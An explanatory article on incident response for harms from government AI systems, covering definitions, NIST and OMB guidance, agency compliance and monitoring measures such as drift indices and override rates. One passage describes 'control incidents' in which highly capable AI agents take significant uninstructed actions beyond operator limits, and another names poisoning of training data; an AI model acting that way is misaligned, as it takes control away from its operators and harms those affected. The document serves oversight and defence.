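# Incident response for harms caused by government AI systems

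## What an AI incident is and what a response plan covers

Incident response is the organised work of noticing that something has gone wrong, limiting the damage, repairing it and learning from it. The practice developed in computer security. Government agencies now need a version of it for the AI systems they use to decide benefits, flag fraud, identify suspects, support clinical care and answer questions from the public. They also need to correct the wrong decisions a faulty system has already made about people, because repairing the system leaves those decisions on file.

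In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had wrongly returned his old driving-licence photograph as a possible match for a still from the shop's security camera, and officers treated him as a suspect. The error occurred without anyone hacking the software.

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system harms people, property or rights, or contributes to such harm. The Williams arrest fits because the software contributed to it, even though the software could not arrest anyone by itself. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. If a detective had checked where Williams was on the day of the theft and dropped the lead, the same wrong match would have been a near miss.

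### Whether harm has to happen first

Official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, treats them separately. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is an "AI hazard".

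The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that share AI policies, defines an incident much more broadly. Its template, which appears as the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, counts an "alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident, so an allegation is enough to start the process. Staff who assess the allegation are to err on the side of finding harm whenever someone can plausibly argue for it. Even a minor expense that the agency can easily refund qualifies.

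Suppose a system wrongly withholds a $60 payment for a week. This is plainly an incident under the Coalition's wording, so somebody has to look at it, but under the OECD wording someone has to argue that it is harm to property or a breach of a protected right. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definition affects what an organisation monitors, reports and investigates. This gives an agency good reason to use the wider definition internally, although it will receive more trivial reports. The agency can then use narrower definitions, such as the EU's "serious incident", to decide which reports must go to a regulator.

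The Coalition's template counts an event as near harm only if an outside factor prevented the harm and that factor was not a safeguard designed to do so. When a caseworker whose job is to review fraud flags catches a bad one, the catch therefore does not count. This is an odd gap, because an agency needs to know if a reviewer goes from catching five bad flags a month to catching fifty. The broader definition of a near miss given above includes these catches.

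### Attacks on AI and harm done by AI

Most agencies already have a procedure for a compromised computer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal body that writes much of the government's security guidance, considered whether AI needs a separate one at a workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST was acting on America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, which directed it to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that the standards, frameworks and toolkits of incident response teams cover AI. The plan also calls for an update to the federal playbooks for cybersecurity incidents, according to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. Security chiefs would have to coordinate with chief AI officers and privacy officials.

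At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone compromises the AI's security, such as by stealing the model or poisoning its training data. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI's development, use or malfunction causes harm without any such compromise. This second category, which includes the Williams arrest, covers criminals' use of a model to plan an attack, hallucinations (fluent false statements) and operational failures in high-stakes settings.

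McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, separates misuse, where someone intends the harm, from accidents. The distinction affects how an agency responds. An officer who runs a face search on a former partner faces discipline, while a model that misreads payslips needs an engineer. Some cases involve both an attack and a malfunction. If an outsider poisons the data behind a benefits model, the security team must respond to the attack, but the claimants whom the model then refuses are as unable to pay their rent as they would be after an accidental error. The City of San José template handles doubtful cases sensibly by having staff contact the AI response lead, the security chief and the lawyers together.

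Raunak and Cihon announced one workstream for each category. One would update NIST's cybersecurity response guidance to address attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, focusing particularly on national security and public safety, so it may not cover harms such as a wrongly stopped pension.

NIST has since published two documents, but neither is a guide for the agency that stopped the pension. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which the document calls "super intelligence" agents, though they may also suit bodies that deploy them. The document centres on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that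 nobody instructed and so breaks the limits its operator set. A fraud model that does only what its operator asked, but does it badly, falls outside that definition.

In November NIST released a report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. The accompanying bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work that includes updating the cybersecurity guidance and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers (the bodies that put a system to use) and users. For now, agencies have to adapt the security guidance themselves.

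### The response cycle

That guidance is Special Publication 800-61, which NIST first issued in 2004 and revised in 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of phases, and the Coalition's template for AI incidents still follows that cycle. The table below applies the phases to a hypothetical case in which a benefits agency's system wrongly flags claimants for fraud. The last column gives the corresponding headings in the 2025 revision, SP 800-61r3.

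| Phase in the 2012 cycle | Computer intrusion | Wrong fraud flags | Heading in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Train responders, back up data | Record normal error rates, name who may pause the system | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Spot the intruder in the logs | Notice that more appeals succeed | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Disconnect machines, remove the malware, restore from backup | Stop the letters, correct the fault, test, restart | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
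| Post-incident activity | Review what happened, update the plan | Review what happened, add tests | Identify (Improvement) |

The Coalition's template counts five phases because it splits containment from eradication and recovery.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* why NIST replaced its circular incident response cycle. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish within a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The revision therefore uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect continue all the time as ordinary risk management, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response to a particular incident. Organisations apply lessons to all six functions as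 soon as they learn them, without waiting for a closing review. This suits AI harm well, because a faulty system may keep deciding cases during the investigation. Organisations can still use whichever cycle suits them, so an agency that has trained its staff on the older phases need not start again.

A plan specifies who carries out these phases and how. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics for an AI response policy. The policy should specify who takes part, who makes decisions during the incident, and who is accountable for the response. It should explain how to triage reports, how to reproduce and verify a failure, and when to watch a system and when to step in. It should also cover custody of the evidence, communications, and who keeps the policy up to date.

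### Where the cycle fits AI harm badly

Computer security assumes an adversary, or at least a breach. Under the legal definition that Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues use, a cybersecurity incident jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or violates law or security policy. On the facts above, the Williams arrest involved no intrusion or leak, so a security team watching only for those would have had nothing to report. In 2021, Brennen and collaborators analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found no attacker in 95% of them. Media reports may miss attacks that victims kept quiet, and the sample predates the spread of chatbots, so the true share today may differ. But a plan that begins with finding the intruder would have helped little in most of those cases. "Eradication" also loses its plain meaning when there is no malware to delete.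 The fault may lie in the training data, in a threshold that a manager chose or in the way staff read a score.

The harm also tends to spread thinly over many decisions. Suppose the invented fraud system screens 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A false positive is an honest claim that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
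|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 1,980 (false positives) | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The system's overall error rate is 2.1%. Its false positive rate, the share of honest claims that it flags, is 2%, and its false negative rate, the share of fraudulent claims that it misses, is 10%. Yet 69% of the people it flags (1,980 of 2,880) are honest, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. An error rate means little unless you know what it is a share of. Which error does more harm depends on how the system is used. Here it is the false positive, which hurts an honest claimant, but with a hospital sepsis alarm it is the false negative, which leaves a patient untreated.

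Each of those 1,980 letters looks the same as the 900 that went to actual fraudsters. A caseworker sees only a handful of them, each with a score and a reason code. Sidhu and colleagues warn that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harm this diffuse, in which case its discovery depends entirely on reports from the people affected. They leave open whether to count it as one incident or many. For an agency, it seems better to log one incident per fault and record how many people it affected, because if staff log each wrong letter separately, every entry looks too small to escalate.

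Some AI failures are hard to reproduce, which is a problem because security analysts normally want to see a fault happen again before believing in it. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can give a claimant wrong advice one day and correct advice the next, in answer to the same question. A fault can also disappear because the vendor (the company that supplies the system or the model inside it) has updated the model, or because the agency's own data has changed. Failure to reproduce a complaint therefore doesn't show that the complainant was mistaken, and only a stored copy of the original output can settle the question. Many scoring models do return the same score every time if the version and the data stay fixed. Even so, according to Brennen, finding the cause can take weeks, and every system should have a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, for handling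 it in the meantime.

The most serious misfit is in recovery. In the revised NIST guidance, Recover means restoring the assets and operations that an incident affected. The recovery steps in the City of San José template are to verify that the system meets its original objective, test it, approve it and return it to use. Neither that list nor Brennen's nine topics includes reviewing the decisions the system has already made. An agency could follow either one fully and restart a corrected fraud model while 1,980 honest people were still accused of fraud.

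### What is different about government

If a retailer's fraud filter wrongly blocks a shopper, the shopper can try another shop, but nobody can apply to a second unemployment office or choose a different police force. A public agency therefore doesn't get the warning that a business gets when its customers leave, and it can't judge how well a service works by whether people keep using it.

Government decisions also carry legal force. An adverse decision, one that takes something from a person or refuses them something, generally stands until someone with authority reverses it. Switching off the model does not cancel debts it has already raised, and the agency may go on collecting them. The step missing from the security cycle is therefore legal as well as technical, because officials need the power to reopen old cases.

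People usually have a right to appeal. The law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* summarises US federal rules that require agencies to offer remedies or appeals for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Appeals correct individual cases and, if someone reads them together, also provide evidence about the system.

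Agencies have their own reasons to collect that evidence. McGregor notes that a company's record of its accidents helps it improve its products but also bears on its legal liability, so such records are sensitive. Governments, as large users of AI, benefit directly from knowing what fails. Agencies are sued too, so their records can also be sensitive, but an agency that buys systems from several vendors gains from a common list of their failures.

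### Systems that run on fixed rules

Several of the best-documented harms involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts by averaging welfare recipients' annual income, and Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. Both ran largely on rules that people had written. M-25-21, the US government's 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI, excludes systems that only follow such rules from its definition of AI. A response plan that used this definition would not cover a repeat of either case.

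A broad scope makes sense because Robodebt and Michigan failed as AI systems do, with one fault repeated across thousands of decisions at a speed no caseworker could match. The person who receives the letter cannot tell whether a neural network or a formula produced it, and often the clerk who takes the complaint cannot either. Many systems combine the two, using a learned score and a fixed cut-off above which the letter goes out. The argument for a narrow scope is that counting every spreadsheet formula as AI would overwhelm the response team, and ordinary administrative error already has its own channels.

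Rule-based systems are in one respect easier to investigate, because the same input gives the same output. Investigators can reproduce an error and, if the records survive, list everyone it affected. A plan can cover these systems by defining its scope by effect, so that it applies to any automated system whose output is a principal basis for adverse decisions. Staff then do not have to settle whether the software counts as AI while notices of those decisions are still going out.

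## What an agency must have ready before an incident

A plan that covers every automated system behind adverse decisions needs a list of those systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, requires most US federal agencies to list their AI systems at least once a year. Russell Vought signed it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for other agencies.

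### Inventory, owner and the power to stop

If an agency has no such list, a clerk who receives a complaint about a letter can't tell that software produced the letter, and will probably treat the problem as a one-off mistake. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that, according to a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024. The SBA posted its first in March 2026. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general found that the inventory left out a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. A borrower whose loan was flagged by the pilot's model would not find it listed in the inventory.

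An agency can start its own list of systems from the federal inventory, but even a complete inventory omits systems that follow fixed rules, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies drop a retired system after reporting it as retired once. People may discover the harm long after that, so the agency should keep retired systems on its list for as long as anyone can challenge their decisions. The list should also show which notices each system produces, since a notice is often all that a complainant has.

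Each entry needs a named owner. Otherwise the programme office can send a complaint to the IT department, which sends it to the vendor, while the letters keep going out. The natural candidate is the official who accepted the system's risk when the agency approved it, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to choose someone who is also accountable for the programme's results.

The owner then needs a team to call. In the City of San José template, the team is a lead and two analysts, with a charter, assigned roles and a checklist. A small agency can draw the team from its existing IT or cybersecurity staff, and the lead can be the chief AI officer, the security chief or the privacy chief. Staff must report six kinds of event to the lead: declining accuracy, signs of algorithmic bias, broken human oversight, a system that has stopped doing its job, harm to someone's livelihood, and the discovery that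 confidential agency data has trained a public AI model. One passage of the template lets the lead judge whether an event is serious enough for a response, but another defines all six as incidents. An agency could reconcile the two by logging every such event and letting the lead decide how large the response should be.

The template also authorises the team to take any steps it thinks necessary to contain an incident. This formally includes switching a system off, but three analysts will hesitate to halt a benefits programme run by someone far senior to them. It is safer to name, for each system, one official and a deputy who may pause it without asking anyone first. If nobody has that authority, the system keeps deciding cases while managers look for someone who can approve a pause.

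The chief AI officer is an awkward choice for this job. A White House fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who promoted a system might also have to decide whether it is hurting people. It would help to give the same power to a second official, such as the head of appeals.

### Baselines and logs

An agency can tell that a system's accuracy has declined only if it recorded the earlier accuracy. In September 2026 the inspector general who oversees the IRS, the tax service, reported on the records for five of the agency's AI uses. One had documents describing how staff tested it, and the other four had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS managers said they had still carried out data checks. That may well be true, but without test records,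 an investigator responding to a complaint has nothing to compare the current figures with.

A single accuracy figure is also a poor baseline, because it can hide a large rise in false accusations. If the invented fraud system's false positive rate rises from 2% to 3%, its overall accuracy falls only from 97.9% to 96.9%, which could be mistaken for noise. But the number of honest people accused per 100,000 claims rises from 1,980 to 2,970. The baseline should record false positives and false negatives separately, along with the share of claims flagged and the share of appeals that succeed.

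With good logs, an agency can find the people a fault affected. A useful log records, for each case, the case number, the time, the data the system received, the model version, any cut-off score, the output, the caseworker's decision and the notice sent. Suppose an office screens 100,000 claims a month and a faulty version ran for nine days. If the log records the model version, staff can pull the roughly 30,000 claims the faulty version scored. Otherwise they may have to recheck a whole year's 1.2 million claims or wait for people to complain. The logs contain a lot of personal data, so the agency needs to restrict access and set a retention period, which must be longer than the time people have to appeal.

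Neither the federal rules nor the template goes this far. M-25-21 calls for processes that enable "traceability", but only where possible. The template's evidence log records serial numbers, network addresses and the name of everyone who handled an item, which suits items such as a seized laptop. It has no field for the version of an AI model, although an agency can add one.

### A fallback process and the staff to run it

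The San José template makes managers responsible for having an alternative or backup ready when a critical system fails. A full manual backup is hard to staff. If checking a claim by hand takes five minutes, checking 100,000 claims a month takes about 8,300 hours, or some 60 full-time people. Few agencies that bought a model to save labour still have that many people to spare. A simpler process may be enough, such as paying claims as they arrive and checking a random 5% by hand, which takes about three people. The agency will then miss most fraud while the model is paused. Senior officials should agree to this in advance, because otherwise the missed fraud becomes the argument for leaving a harmful system running.

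Sometimes the manual process was failing before the agency adopted AI. The refugee resettlement office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about children released from its care. The office listed an AI tool to extract data from the forms and cited a shortage of reviewers as a reason for its backlog, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out*. If the tool failed, the same short-staffed team would have to process the forms by hand, so a workable fallback plan would need borrowed staff or an order of priority for the forms.

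These arrangements belong in the short-term containment plan that Brennen, of the US government-backed investor In-Q-Tel, recommends. For the fraud model, one page might be enough. It would list the people who may pause the model and set out what happens to flags it has already raised, who screens claims during the pause and how long they can continue. Four of Brennen's nine policy topics concern people's roles, and an agency can settle all four before an incident occurs.

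### Contracts with vendors

Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the system's origin, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). FedScoop reported before the April deadline that all but one of the FBI's high-impact uses relied on systems from vendors that the bureau's inventory did not name. In such cases, the vendor may keep the logs on its own computers and may update the model without telling anyone.

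Under M-25-21, agencies must plan to reassess a high-impact system after a "significant modification", such as an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading, but they can't do so if they don't know about the change. The memorandum suggests contract terms on data rights, performance monitoring and avoiding dependence on one vendor, but it does not list access to logs or notice of model changes.

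An agency should therefore write these terms itself. The contract should at least require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, hand over logs within a fixed number of hours and keep the previous version available so that staff can rerun old cases. It should also let the agency suspend use without penalty. Without these terms, investigators must negotiate for evidence with a company that may fear a lawsuit. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from past AI purchases, and an agency should start with the terms it lacked in its last incident.

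### Rehearsals

The template calls for responders to keep a kit with a notebook, two computers and a paper contact list. It also calls for a tabletop exercise at least once a year, in which the team talks through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel's version of the exercise is a 60-minute role-play about a fictional system. In one scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked video while officials are using it to judge whether a clip with grave geopolitical consequences is real.

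A benefits agency would probably learn more from rehearsing a more ordinary failure, such as a vendor updating the fraud model on a Friday afternoon and the number of flags doubling. Participants would have to phone the person who can pause the model, get the vendor's logs and list everyone flagged since the update. They should actually make the calls and run the query, because a discussion will not reveal that the phone number is out of date or that the log has no version field. An agency that skips this exercise will discover these problems during an incident, while letters are going out.

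### What the US federal rules require

M-25-21 puts its main safeguards on high-impact AI. For a use to qualify, the decisions or actions that rest principally on its output must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six things, which Vought lists:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
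- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision. They include detecting fraud against government services, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

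For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment. If the agency can't see the code, model or data, it must query the system and observe the outputs, or have the vendor run the agency's test data.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on people's rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the system checks it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
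3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harm, including harm from changes to the system, its data or its use.
4. Train the people who operate it and act on its output.
5. Provide human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm "when practicable".
6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

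Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Even then, agencies must apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must publish a summary. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices, and the whole memorandum excludes AI in national security systems.

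The memorandum does not require an incident response plan or any reporting of incidents. Its closest requirement is a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level. It sets no deadline for acting on harm and does not require agencies to look for other people affected by the same fault. OMB's inventory instructions have nine questions on risk management for deployed high-impact uses, covering matters such as testing, fail-safes and appeals, but none about whether anything has gone wrong.

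OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to create, by 11 March 2026, a process for staff to report language-model outputs that violate its principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. M-25-21 gives staff no process for reporting harmful outputs, such as a chatbot telling a veteran the wrong filing date. An agency could extend the required process to harmful outputs with little extra work.

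M-25-21 still appears to be in force, unamended. The White House list of OMB memoranda included it on 9 July 2026 and showed no later title indicating an amendment, and inspectors general were still assessing agencies against it in late September. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that an executive order of 29 September directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" but does not change the legal definitions.

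### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table summarises the findings published in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position around 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review and finished monitoring rules |
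| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Said it had terminated nothing; its inventory did not grade uses by risk |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
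| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products; waived independent review for a document search tool |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update and did not reply |

Most of these entries rely on what the agencies themselves reported. A completed field also doesn't mean the work was done well, so the Veterans Affairs record shows little more than that someone answered the questions for 90 systems. At the Justice Department, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment as the deadline approached, according to MeriTalk.

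FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the department's July inventory update with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its description of the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields too. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. It retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Even though the tool will produce no new scores, anyone wrongly rated a five in 2023 would need the old records to show the error.

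Agencies across the government listed 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, and Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required information on safeguards. Agencies began publishing those inventories in January, so the figure partly reflects work still under way. But the IRS told its inspector general that it would not complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses until November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

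### The argument over lighter rules

One argument for light rules is that a safeguard does some harm when it delays a good system, for example by leaving a claimant to wait three months for a decision. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. The rules sensibly cut duplication in several ways. Agencies can report 20 everyday uses, such as scheduling meetings, collectively. Separate reports on these uses would not help anyone investigate a wrongful debt. Agencies may also extend an existing appeals process to AI decisions.

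The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, applied this reasoning in an August 2026 memo, described in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM advised that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. It argues that if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review provides its own justification for the decision, so the AI is not a principal basis for it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can still strongly affect who gets the job.

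Agencies often use the "principal basis" test. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine. FedScoop found that only two of nearly 450 uses at HHS carry the high-impact label. One HHS tool that lost its earlier safety label extracts details about parents from notices on separated children. HHS reasons that extracting data is not a principal basis for any decision, but if the tool missed a parent's details, staff might take longer to trace that parent.

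The inspector general believes the SBA's fraud pilot is high-impact under the memorandum, but SBA managers, working from the same text, told investigators that it was not. The pilot could flag loans as fraudulent, and the memorandum lists fraud detection among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. Classifying the pilot as high-impact might still have changed little, because a properly certified pilot is exempt anyway.

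None of this proves that reclassified systems have hurt anyone, and some of the changes look reasonable, since an office assistant such as Copilot seldom decides anyone's benefits. Agencies also kept the high-risk designation for 175 of the uses that Brookings could match with earlier inventories and removed it from 32.

A downgrade removes every mandatory practice, including the monitoring that would show whether the downgrade was right. OPM's argument depends on officials reviewing the AI's work properly. In the Williams case, officers had the opportunity to check the match and still treated him as a suspect. If reviewers begin to approve whatever the system suggests, the AI becomes the basis for the decision, and the agency would no longer be required to monitor for that change.

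A reasonable compromise would let agencies drop the full impact assessment for a downgraded system but require them to keep its inventory entry, owner, logs and containment plan. Speed is a weak reason to drop these too, since they take far less work than an assessment and mostly record what the agency needs to know to run the system at all.

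## Detecting harm by measuring the system's decisions

An agency that has recorded a baseline and kept logs can notice a system getting worse before anyone complains. Watching the logs for trends takes little effort, but to learn how many decisions are wrong, people have to check an audit sample, a random selection of decisions that they review in full whether or not anyone complained.

### Changes in the incoming data

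Drift is a change after deployment in the data a system receives or in how well its outputs fit reality. A common measure of drift in the incoming data is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to monitor credit scores. To calculate it, staff divide a variable such as age into bins and record the share of claimants in each bin when the agency approved the system (q) and the share now (p). They then add up (p − q) ln(p/q) over all the bins, where ln is the natural logarithm. The total is zero if the shares haven't changed, and every bin whose share has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount.

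| Age of claimant | Share at approval (q) | Share now (p) | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| 35 to 54 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 55 and over | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| PSI | | | 0.1374 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 is a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 is minor and above 0.2 is significant. The change in the table therefore counts as minor. But in an office with 20,000 claims a month, it means that 3,000 more of them now come from people aged 55 and over, which is serious if the model works badly for older people. PSI measures only how much the makeup of the population has changed, so it can't show whether the model works well for the groups that have grown.

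PSI can also trigger an alarm over a small change. A single small bin can dominate the total, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025). For example, a group that grows from 0.5% to 5% of claimants adds 0.10 by itself. The paper also derives a standard error for PSI, so staff can test whether a change is larger than chance would produce.

Small offices are the most likely to get false alarms from chance variation. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data in which nothing had changed. With the alarm set at a PSI of 0.2, batches of 50 cases a day triggered it on all 30 days. Batches of 150 triggered it on about 12 days, batches of 200 on fewer than two, and batches of 300 or more on almost none. When 50 cases are split into ten bins, each bin holds about five people, so its share varies widely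 from day to day by chance. An office that size should pool its cases over a week or more before calculating the PSI, or it could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions without sorting people into bins. In the same simulation, that test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, and it detected real drift on up to 90% of days.

No measure of inputs can detect a change in what the right answer is. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) introduced artificial drift into about 590,000 card transactions. The monitors caught every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the inputs' relation to fraud. The same thing happens in a benefits office if the legislature raises the income limit on 1 July and nobody updates the model. July's applicants look just like June's, so the population stability index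 stays near zero while the model refuses people who now qualify. A simple precaution is to retest the system whenever the law or policy behind it changes, whatever the drift figures are.

### Output rates and staff overrides

An output rate is the share of cases that get a particular result, such as a refusal or a fraud flag. Changes show up in it quickly because it is calculated from every decision. The hypothetical fraud system described earlier flags 2,880 of 100,000 claims a month, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than about 160. If it flags 3,500 next month, something has changed, though the cause could be a real increase in fraud.

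The rate can also stay the same while the decisions get worse. If the system still flags 2,880 claims but catches 600 fraudsters instead of 900, the number of honest people it flags rises from 1,980 to 2,280.

The override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, is harder to interpret. It may rise because the system is making more mistakes, and it may fall because the system has improved or because staff have stopped checking. Agencies can test whether staff are still checking by giving reviewers some cases the system did not flag, without saying which they are.

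The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments of a benefit called Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and randomly chosen low-risk ones. They do not see a risk score or know that the model made the referral. In the year to March 2025, staff found fraud 2.9 times as often in the high-risk requests as in the random sample. Because staff did not see the scores, this is decent evidence that they were not simply agreeing with the model.

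The ratio alone doesn't show how many honest people the model stopped. If staff found fraud in 2% of the random sample, for example, they would find it in 5.8% of the flagged requests, and about 94 of every 100 people flagged would be honest.

### Why true outcomes are often missing

Calculating an error rate requires knowing what the right decisions were. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable.

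Solozobov calls the wait for outcomes the "blind period" and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. Late outcomes can also make a failing system look good. If claimants eventually overturn 2% of refusals but only 0.5% within the first month, last month's refusals will appear to have a quarter of the error rate of last year's, even if nothing has changed. Staff can avoid this by comparing decisions at the same age, for example by counting how many of each month's refusals claimants overturned within three months.

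Some outcomes stay unknown because nobody looks for them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child-maltreatment hotlines, where the agency learns whether a report was justified only if a worker decides to investigate it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists instances in policing, hiring, financial auditing and medical testing.

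*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the error rate among investigated cases can differ from the true rate because the people staff investigate differ from the rest in ways the records do not capture. Collecting more of the same data does not correct this difference.

The invented fraud system shows how hard the hidden errors are to find. If staff investigate only the flagged claims, they will find the 1,980 honest claims that were wrongly flagged, but none of the 100 fraudulent claims among the 97,120 that the system let through. A random check of 500 unflagged claims would find, on average, only 0.5 fraudulent claims, and staff would have to check about 9,700 to find ten. A fraud office may reasonably decide that this isn't worth it, but on a child-protection hotline each missed case may be a child in danger. A child-protection agency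 could check more of the reports that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

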